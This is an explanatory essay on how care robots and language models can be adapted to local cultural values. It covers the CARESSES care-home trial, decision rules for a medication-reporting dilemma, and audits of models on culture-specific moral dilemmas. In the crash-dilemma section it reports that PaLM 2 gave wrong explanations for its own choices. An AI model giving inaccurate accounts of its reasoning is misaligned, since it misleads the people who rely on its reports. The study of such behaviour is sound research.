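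A Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one thing depends on others, then adjusts related guesses. In an invented example, 40% of people in a group pray at home. Of those who do, 70% celebrate a certain festival, compared with 10% of those who don't. If a user from this group mentions celebrating the festival, the probability that she prays at home rises from 40% to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.06), or about 82%. The robot might then ask whether she would like some quiet time for prayer.

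### Whether CARESSES avoided stereotypes

To avoid stereotyping, the project's robot treats any assumption based on the user's culture as a guess, checks it with the user, and has information about things outside that culture. Sgorbissa and colleagues note that a robot that could discuss only Bollywood films would be of little use to an Indian who prefers Clint Eastwood.

But a question can convey a stereotype even if the robot accepts any answer. Under the guidelines, the robot asks Englishwomen about bridge and book clubs, and Indians about their favourite Hindi film, though a Tamil speaker from Chennai might not watch Hindi films. In a scenario from Bruno and colleagues, the robot infers from a woman's sari that she is Indian and chooses its greeting accordingly. This is close to the sorting by origin that Loke warned about, and asking her would have been safer.

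In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri object that most roboticists equate culture with nationality, which ignores subcultures, hides nuances and leaves out refugees and stateless people. *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* argues that the methods robots use to store and reason about knowledge are inadequate for something as changeable as culture. CARESSES partly addresses this by letting probabilities change, but somebody still had to decide what the English, Indian and Japanese profiles contained.

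The method works best for manners and small talk, because a wrong guess about tea does little harm and the user can correct it. The woman could not take back a report to her son. Knowing her culture could reasonably help a robot decide what to ask her, but a probability of 0.7 would be a poor reason to reveal a secret.

### What the care-home trial found

In 2019 the CARESSES project tested Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The team randomly assigned residents to a culturally competent robot, a more limited robot or usual care without a robot. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the 33 residents who completed the trial. Fifteen identified mainly as English, fifteen as Indian and three as Japanese, and their average age was almost 82.

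Residents in both robot groups had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Only the culturally competent robot began with knowledge of the resident's culture, so the limited one might greet an English resident with a bow or ask about sumo wrestling. Both adapted to the individual in the second week, but only the culturally competent robot used what it had learned on one topic to guess about others. The table shows average emotional wellbeing scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

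| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally competent robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Limited robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care only | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The culturally competent robot group differed statistically significantly from the usual care group (p = 0.019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Loneliness fell slightly in both robot groups and rose slightly under usual care, but these differences were not significant.

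The trial gives much weaker evidence for the benefit of cultural knowledge than for the benefit of having a robot at all. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference in wellbeing between residents who had the culturally competent robot and those who had the other one. At the end, residents also rated the robots' cultural competence similarly, at 22.4 out of 28 for the culturally competent robot and 21.3 for the other. Cultural knowledge may still help, because the groups were so small that the trial would probably have missed any difference between the robots smaller than about one standard deviation.

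Even the advantage over usual care is uncertain. Most of it came from a 15-point fall among residents without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed not to get one. They also compared the groups on twelve outcomes. If these were independent and the robots had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

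The CARESSES team originally planned to include reminders to take medicine, but left them out of the trial because of ethical concerns. The robot in the trial offered conversation, music, games and calls to relatives, so the results cannot show how cultural knowledge would affect a dispute about missed tablets.

### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated such a dispute. They gave the robot a "character", an idea from virtue ethics, so that a care provider could adapt the robot to local expectations. The character consists of three numbers: how much weight the robot gives to the user's autonomy, how much it gives to her wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

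For each possible action, the robot checks whether its rules permit it. It then looks up the most similar cases in a library, where an experienced care practitioner has judged which actions are acceptable. If the rules and the practitioner's judgments agree, the robot follows them. If they disagree, its choice depends on its character. For example, it may break a rule when the practitioner's judgments support doing so, but only if the benefits and risks are within the limits its character sets.

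Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six versions of the medication dilemma. When the user refused a painkiller and had missed no earlier doses, two characters eventually logged the refusal, one kept reminding her, and the one most concerned with wellbeing alerted a care worker.

The version closest to the woman's case involved a medicine of medium importance, such as blood-pressure tablets, and two earlier missed doses. All four characters alerted the care worker as soon as the user had acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine. The rules and the practitioner agreed, so character had no influence. To protect the woman's secret, even a care home that set its robot to favour autonomy as strongly as possible would have had to change the rules or the case library, which contained one practitioner's opinions.

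Two ethicists rated the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5, and only one of their 48 ratings was below 3. They had to take the robot's character into account, so a high rating may partly mean that the robot acted in character. One ethicist had expected the two most autonomy-focused robots to overrule the practitioner in the blood-pressure case, and gave both a 3.

Three numbers also cannot express every reasonable preference. As Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge, no setting would make the robot alert someone at once about a missed painkiller but only log a missed blood-pressure tablet. A care home might want this for a resident who tends to hide severe pain. However, staff can trace the robot's decision to particular cases and correct them, which is harder if the judgement comes from a language model.

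### Averages and regret in the medication case

A robot needs a default for its first day, before the woman has chosen any settings. Suppose that people in her country hold one of two outlooks. People with the family-centred outlook see her health as a family matter, and people with the autonomy-centred outlook see it as her own. In this invented example, three possible defaults each have a score out of ten under each outlook.

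| Default | Family-centred (80% of people) | Autonomy-centred (20%) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the son | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Ask her first, tell if in danger | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Tell no one | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 8 |

The average weights each outlook by the share of people who hold it. Telling the son averages 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. Asking first averages 7.0, so a maker that wants the highest average will design the robot to tell the son.

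Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score any option gets under the same outlook. Telling the son has a regret of 0 under the family-centred outlook, but 9 − 1 = 8 under the autonomy-centred one. Asking first has a regret of 2 under each. A maker that wants to minimise the largest regret will therefore design the robot to ask first.

The average takes into account how many people hold each outlook, but the option it favours can change abruptly. Telling the son has the highest average only if more than 75% of people are family-centred. Two countries at 74% and 76% would get robots that treat the same request differently, although a survey could hardly detect the difference between them.

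Minimising the largest regret ignores how many people hold each outlook, so the robot would ask first even if 99% of people were family-centred. This makes the rule vulnerable to rare, extreme views. Suppose one person in a thousand thinks a robot should never discuss anyone's health, and scores asking first and telling the son at 1 each and telling no one at 10. Asking first and telling the son now each have a largest regret of 9. Telling no one has a largest regret of 8, so the rule selects it, even though about 80% of people like that option least. Before using the rule, a maker would have to decide which outlooks are reasonable enough to count.

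Both rules assume that the robot must treat everyone alike. If each household could choose its own setting and everyone in it agreed, every household could get its favourite option, with a score of 9, which is a strong argument for user settings. But settings don't help when the mother is autonomy-centred and her son is family-centred, because each of them gives the other's favourite option a 1.

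### Whether such scores are comparable

These calculations treat a point from one outlook as equal to a point from the other, but the two might not be equal. The autonomy-centred drop from 7 to 1 may represent a betrayal, while the family-centred drop from 9 to 7 represents a day or two of worry. If autonomy-centred points were worth just over a third more than family-centred ones, asking first would have the higher average.

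The regret rule is less sensitive, and would still favour asking first unless one outlook's points were worth more than four times the other's. A maker unsure how to compare the scores therefore has an extra reason to choose asking first.

The robot could try to put everyone on the same scale by giving each outlook's best option 10 and its worst 0. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and would give a mild preference about the robot's tone of voice as much weight as a deep conviction about betrayal. Counting votes avoids comparing scores but ignores how strongly people feel, so the 80% would win every time.

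Some people would refuse to give scores at all. If someone believes that breaking a confidence is simply wrong, giving telling the son a score of 1 point misrepresents that belief, because enough relief for him could then outweigh the breach. If the maker accepts the prohibition, it belongs in the shared floor, outside the calculation.

Even one person's considerations can be hard to add up. Wen and Williams designed a deliberately simple formula for how a robot should respond to wrongdoing, in which the value of a remark is its moral benefit minus the embarrassment it causes in front of each observer. They then explained what the formula leaves out. Being embarrassed in front of twelve people is much worse than in front of two, but being embarrassed in front of 112 is hardly worse than in front of 102. Some embarrassment may do good, and a victim may not want a robot to speak up for her.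 Such a model can help show which assumptions a decision depends on, but a maker shouldn't treat the difference between scores of 7.4 and 7.0 as a measurement.

### Whether mother or son controls the setting

If a user setting controls whether the robot reports to a woman's son, the maker still has to decide whether the user is the mother or the son. The son may set up the robot before he gives it to his mother, and she may never open the menu. The CARESSES project let relatives and carers enter information during setup, although its guidelines gave older people the final decision on what the robot should do for them. In practice, families can still have considerable power. Three residents invited to join the trial did not take part because their families refused consent.

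While the mother is competent to decide, she should control what the robot reports about her, because the information is about her body and the robot is in her home. Her son also has a legitimate claim, since he pays for the robot and may have to look after her if she has a stroke. But he can ring her and ask if he is worried, while she could protect herself from his control of the setting only by hiding the tablets or unplugging the robot. He could still control matters that mainly concern him, such as the subscription and how often the app sends him notifications.

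A family-centred critic could object that this is not neutral, because it makes the mother's consent decisive before anyone has asked which outlook the household holds. One reply is that a mother who has control can still let the robot report everything to her son, but if he had control, she could not choose to keep information from him. The critic may answer that the power to shut out a son already damages the family. The maker then has to take a side, and it should say openly that the shared floor takes one.

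Joint control gives great power to whoever chose the default. If the mother and son must both agree to any change, the son can keep the robot reporting if it reports by default, and the mother can keep it quiet if it doesn't. A better compromise would be to give her control and tell the son before he pays that he will receive reports only if she agrees. He can then decide whether to buy the robot, and he will know that a lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean she is well.

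The case is hardest when the user's competence changes. In January she might tell the robot to inform her son if she misses three doses of her medication, and in June she might ask it to tell no one. If she is as capable in June as she was in January, she has changed her mind, and the robot should follow the later instruction. If she has developed dementia, the earlier instruction may better express what she values. The robot can't tell from three missed doses whether she has changed her mind or developed dementia, so someone qualified, such as her doctor, would have to assess her before control passed to anyone else.

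## Whether language models can follow local values

A robot that relies on rules and a case library can only apply what its designers or a care practitioner wrote down. A growing number of robots instead make some decisions with a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Nobody writes such a robot's moral rules one by one, so its maker has to test whether it makes the choices that people in a given place would want.

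### How a language model makes a robot's choices

In the medication case, software would first turn what the robot has seen and heard into text, including the woman's request for secrecy. The maker would add instructions and perhaps a list of permitted actions. The model would output something like "remind her again", and another program would turn that into speech, a movement or a message. Models usually select words partly at random from the more likely ones, so the robot could send a message on one day and not on another, even if the situation were the same.

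The values in these replies come partly from the text the model learned from and partly from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) notes that both draw unevenly on the world's languages and regions, which makes Western views especially prominent. A maker can try to fit the model to a place in four ways:

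- use the local language, in the hope that it brings its speakers' values with it;
- state in the prompt where the robot is and whom it serves;
- give examples of how people there tend to decide similar cases;
- train the model further, for instance on local people's answers to a survey.

Prompts are easy to change, which also makes them easy to misuse. *The Culture Within* (2026) points out that cultural claims in prompts may be outdated, stereotyped or wrong, and that models often defer to them over what they have learned. If the son typed during setup that parents in his culture have no secrets from their children, the robot might report on his mother because of that one sentence. Further training would be harder for him to undo, but it requires data on the right question. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, which covers people's views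 on religion, politics and work in dozens of countries, but not on what a care robot may tell a son.

### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

A model could reflect people's different values in three ways, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) credits to a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully follows an outlook that someone has chosen for it.
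- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many replies, the model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's.

Overton pluralism suits advice. If the son asks whether he should press his mother to take her tablets, the robot can explain why some families would and others wouldn't. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer in this way. But when the robot has to act, it needs another way to choose, because it can't both send the report and withhold it.

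Steerable pluralism fits user settings, because the woman could choose the outlook, but it is hard to tell whether the model follows it. *Whose Alignment?* found that models with about equally accurate decisions could differ greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's policy. A model might therefore act in line with the woman's choice in every case the maker tested, then depart from it in an unfamiliar one.

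Matching the proportions of a population's answers is useful for predicting what people think, but an odd way to decide what to do. Suppose 70% of people want care robots to tell sons when their mothers miss tablets. A robot that told a random 70% of sons would do what a randomly chosen person wanted only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always told them would do so 70% of the time. The first robot would also keep secrets for mothers picked at random, rather than for those who had asked it to.

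Each of these aims requires deciding whose judgements determine success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A model could match a country's answers perfectly and still be wrong about most members of a minority there.

### Crash dilemmas for language models, 2023 and 2024

Researchers first compared models with people by giving the models text versions of the Moral Machine's crash scenarios. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four models in English. Most spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as human players did, but their preferences were often stronger. Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it to explain choices to spare the smaller group, it often answered, wrongly, that fewer people would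 die, so a model's stated reason may be poor evidence of why it made a choice.

A larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models. Among those that anyone could download, larger models tended to be closer to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones.

Neither study varied the language. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), Vida, Damken and Lauscher gave models 6,500 dilemmas in each of ten languages. The answers changed with the language, but not in ways that matched its speakers' preferences. One version of Llama 3 tended to save pets over humans and fewer people over more. GPT-3.5 tended to save the smaller group in this study and the larger one in Takemoto's, perhaps because Takemoto's prompt was worded slightly differently, asking which outcome was "better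 for autonomous driving". *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a later test in 107 languages, which found only weak agreement with national preferences for most of its 19 models.

### Nine decisions about whom to help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, adapted these tests from cars to social robots. They asked whom to help first instead of whom to spare, and wrote nine scenarios based on reviews of where people use such robots.

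| | Larger or smaller group | Younger or older person | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Therapy for three residents with dementia, or for one | A calming session for a distressed child, or for a grandparent with dementia | Rehabilitation for a chief executive, or for a homeless patient |
| Education | Tutoring for five failing students, or for two | The only respirator for a student in their 20s, or for one in their 70s | The last robotics kit for a prize-winning student, or for an ordinary one |
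| Public services | An escape route for three wheelchair users, or for one | The last benefits application for a young adult, or for an older one | The last rebooked ticket for a celebrity, or for an ordinary traveller |

In each scenario, whoever goes without suffers a broadly similar harm, such as a night of distress or lung damage from smoke. The prompts were in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and one that the paper calls DeepSeek R1 but lists under the identifier "deepseek-chat".

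Ng and Kasneci used four kinds of prompt. The plain one described only the robot's role and the choice. The second added that the robot was in a particular country, mainly served local people and should typically reflect their values. The third also asked the model to reason step by step. The fourth and longest added examples of local tendencies, such as that people in the country often prioritize the many over the few but sometimes do the opposite.

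They ran every combination of model, scenario, kind of prompt and country 100 times, which makes 9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions. The 100 answers for one combination are called a "cell", and there are 576 cells.

### The rescaled country score and Kendall's tau

For comparison with people, Ng and Kasneci took country scores from the Moral Machine's website, which rescales each AMCE across 117 countries:

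score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) ÷ (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

The country with the weakest preference gets 0.00 and the one with the strongest gets 1.00. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people, but its AMCE is 0.374, which means its players still spared the larger group about 69% of the time. A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, so it doesn't mean indifference. Ng and Kasneci call it the median, but more or fewer than half of the countries could lie below it.

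The researchers asked only whether a model favoured the larger group more in countries where players had favoured it more. They didn't expect a robot to help that group exactly as often as players had spared it in a crash. Kendall's tau measures this agreement by comparing countries two at a time. Here are the real human scores for sparing more people, with invented answers from a model.

| Country | Human score | Times the model helps the larger group, out of 100 |
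|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 100 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 90 |
| China | 0.21 | 95 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 95 |

The four countries form six pairs. The United States has a higher human score than the other three, and the model also helps the larger group more often there, so those three pairs are in the right order. Mexico has a higher human score than China and Japan, but the model helps the larger group less often in Mexico, so those two pairs are in the wrong order. China and Japan are tied in the model's answers, so that pair counts as neither. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.17.

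Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. A model that always helped the larger group in all four countries would have six ties and a tau of 0. Tau doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so a model that chose the larger group 54, 53, 52 and 51 times, in the order of the table, would score 1 even though those differences could easily be chance.

### What the audit found

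Over all 864 pairs, tau was 0.086, so only about 74 more pairs were in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. Gemini scored 0.069, GPT-4o 0.009 and DeepSeek −0.051.

Ties were common because models gave the same answer all 100 times in 52% of cells. GPT-4o's answers about larger and smaller groups rarely depended on the country, and Ng and Kasneci classified 83% of those cells as showing no cultural difference.

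The models' choices also differed from one another, and a single model sometimes favoured the higher-status person in one scenario and the lower-status person in another. In the English status scenarios, DeepSeek helped the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini about 90%, so whether a homeless patient goes first could depend on which company's model a hospital buys. GPT-4o chose the homeless patient over the chief executive every time in 9 of 16 cells, but chose the celebrity over the ordinary traveller every time in 14 of 16.

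Ng and Kasneci counted a cell as well calibrated if it met two conditions. The country had to be in the right order relative to the other three more often than in the wrong order, and the model had to choose, at least half the time, the option that Moral Machine players favoured. About 31% of English and Spanish cells met both conditions, compared with about 18% of Chinese and Japanese ones.

| | English, US | Spanish, Mexico | Chinese, China | Japanese, Japan |
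|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met both conditions | 31% | 32% | 19% | 17% |
| Right order, but usually chose the other option | 8% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| Right order in total | 39% | 40% | 37% | 44% |

Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models are calibrated nearly twice as well for Western contexts, but the bottom row makes this less clear, because the gap disappears and Japan does best if only the order counts. Human scores are high in the United States and Mexico, so a model could meet both conditions for those countries by choosing the favoured option almost every time, and this happened in about two-thirds of the successful English and Spanish cells. Japan's scores are low, so a model usually had to choose that option less often than elsewhere to get the order right, and could easily end up choosing it less than half the time. The Western advantage therefore depends on the second condition, which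 makes sense only if people who favour the young or the many in a crash would also favour them when a robot has ten minutes to spare.

### Which prompts helped

| Prompt | Tau | Cells with 100 identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.05 | 59% |
| Country stated | 0.05 | 67% |
| Country and step-by-step reasoning | −0.08 | 27% |
| Country, reasoning and local examples | 0.32 | 57% |

Stating the country did not help overall. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more varied but ordered more pairs of countries incorrectly than correctly. Only the local examples clearly improved the match, raising the share of cells in the right order from 31% to 81% in the status scenarios and from 33% to 63% in the age scenarios. But in the scenarios about larger and smaller groups, the share fell from 46% to 25%, and GPT-4o's tau did not improve.

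This success is less impressive because Ng and Kasneci based the examples on the same country scores they used to mark the answers. They reply that if the examples had simply hinted at the answers, the gains would have been more even. That doesn't follow, since a hint could change a model's answers about age but not about numbers if the model already strongly favored the larger group. The results suggest that models are better at following a description of local values than at supplying one. A maker would still have to write an accurate description, and Ng and Kasneci think such long prompts are impractical for a robot in conversation.

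### What newer models know about local values

Ng and Kasneci tested four models in April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Studies from 2026 test the same ways of adapting a model to a place on more recent models, though they do not repeat the nine scenarios.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured the gap between a model's answers and those of people in each country, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked in the local language without naming a country, GPT-5.4's gap was about 0.34. Telling the model that the user came from the country barely changed the gap, but asking how a person from there would answer reduced it to 0.27. The same question reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap only from 0.31 to 0.29. Across the models, the gap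 shrank most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and only slightly on trust in institutions.

GPT-5.4 could therefore predict local opinion better than it reflected that opinion in its own answers. A maker could have a robot predict local opinion before it acts. But *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* warns that a model can match national averages by relying on assumptions about a country. Even if a robot correctly predicted that most Jordanians are religious, it could not infer from this whether a particular Jordanian wants to pray.

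Models do worse on everyday manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The ratings covered 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a funeral. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at about half their real size or less. For the typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the real ratings across societies was between .23 and .33. They were better on kissing and flirting than on reading a newspaper or talking, which is a problem for care robots because they talk to people all day.

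Prompts in the local language helped modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society in the prompt, three models gave answers closer to their own estimates for the United States than to their estimates for any other society. A robot maker that leaves the country out of the prompt may therefore end up with something like an American default.

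Language can also change a robot's manner. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations with its model Claude to measure how the values in the answers vary. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports that Claude's Arabic answers were warmer and used more polite phrasing. Arabic-speaking customers may welcome this, but treating each language as having one outlook would be a mistake. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the political difference between a model's answers in two languages could shrink or reverse when the topic changed.

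Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better. But a single good match with human answers would not be enough. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models rank moral values consistently. For example, a model that puts fairness above loyalty, and loyalty above authority, should also put fairness above authority. Only GPT-5.2 came close, and even it failed in some sets of scenarios. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios made models' ratings less similar to people's. People will word the same request to a robot in different ways, so a maker would have to test many versions of the same case.

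### Weaknesses in the audit's design

The human scores date from 2016 and 2017 and share the weaknesses of the Moral Machine's volunteer sample. Ng and Kasneci also used only one scenario for each combination of setting and dilemma, so they cannot easily tell whether a model's answers depend on people's age or on a detail of the scenario, such as respirators. They changed the country and the language together because a robot in Japan would normally speak Japanese, but this means they can't show which of the two affected the answers.

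The order of the options is a more serious problem. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have seemed to favour all three. To check for this, Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every cell's share of A answers, and tau barely changed. But subtracting the same amount everywhere hardly affects the order of the countries, so this check could not detect a bias that was stronger in Spanish than in Japanese. Swapping the options would detect it, but Ng and Kasneci leave a full test of that to future work. A strong bias towards A in every case is unlikely, since the models always chose B in 64 of the 302 cells where every answer was the same.

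Ng and Kasneci also treat identical answers as a warning sign, because these dilemmas are contested and a fixed rule leaves no room for doubt. That worry is fair when a model ignores relevant details, but the details within a cell stayed the same, and the answers varied because models choose words randomly. If the robot helped one patient on Monday and passed over another in exactly the same position on Tuesday, the second patient could reasonably object.

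### The chief executive and the homeless patient

In the rehabilitation scenario, both patients have had surgery and will lose mobility if they miss the session. To get a tau of 1, a robot would have to favour the chief executive most often in Mexico, where the human score for status is 0.63, then in the United States (0.52), China (0.43) and Japan (0.37). A maker that trained its robot to improve its score on this scenario would therefore be training it to discriminate by status. A robot that tossed a fair coin in every country would have an expected tau of 0, because its choices would differ between countries only by chance. One that always chose the patient who arrived first would ignore status and do no better.

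Ng and Kasneci don't recommend this. They say the scores describe public preferences, and that anti-discrimination law or people's rights may require the same rule everywhere. Their audit is still useful here because it showed that some models strongly favour one status or the other, though a low tau on status is not in itself a fault.

A society's freedom to honour rank may justify a rule about manners, such as whom to greet first, but not one about treatment, because the homeless patient also belongs to that society and would be harmed by its preference. Robots that copied Moral Machine players would also tend to favour the rich most in the countries with the most unequal incomes.

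Equal treatment regardless of status should therefore be part of the shared floor. A robot could still take need into account. If the homeless patient has nowhere to practise the exercises and the chief executive has a private physiotherapist, the robot has a good reason to help the homeless patient first, whether in Mexico or Japan.

### From crashes to care

Reasonable people disagree more about age and numbers, so there is a stronger case for letting local preferences influence a robot on those questions. But it isn't clear that the Moral Machine measured the relevant preferences. In the home scenario, the child and the grandparent each risk one bad night, whereas someone killed in a crash loses the rest of their life. A person who would spare the child in a crash could calm the grandparent first without contradicting themselves, particularly since someone with dementia may wander out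 of the house.

Ng and Kasneci acknowledge the problem and assume only that the order of countries is the same for care as for crashes, even if the strength of the preferences differs. This could be true if one general attitude, such as respect for older people, influences both sets of preferences. But the order could change if people in one country put children first when lives are at stake and grandparents first at home, while people in another make no such distinction. Ng and Kasneci say that they cannot verify the assumption with their data.

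In the study's own results, models given Chinese prompts strongly favoured the child in 14 of 16 cells about the calming session, but favoured the older adult in 13 of 16 cells about the benefits application. The models may have been inconsistent, or they may have responded sensibly to different needs. A robot maker cannot determine which from a single score for how much Chinese players favour the young in a crash.

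Researchers could address this by presenting the nine scenarios to people in the four countries, with the options in random order. If 60% of Japanese respondents chose to help the grandparent first, many of the Japanese cells that the audit marked down for choosing the older person would match local opinion.

None of the nine scenarios involves a secret, so a maker would need a separate test for the medication case. The test could vary the language, the country and the recipient of the report, and include versions in which the woman refuses permission for the report. If the model respected her refusal in English but reported her in Japanese, the maker should not assume that the difference came from knowledge of Japan.
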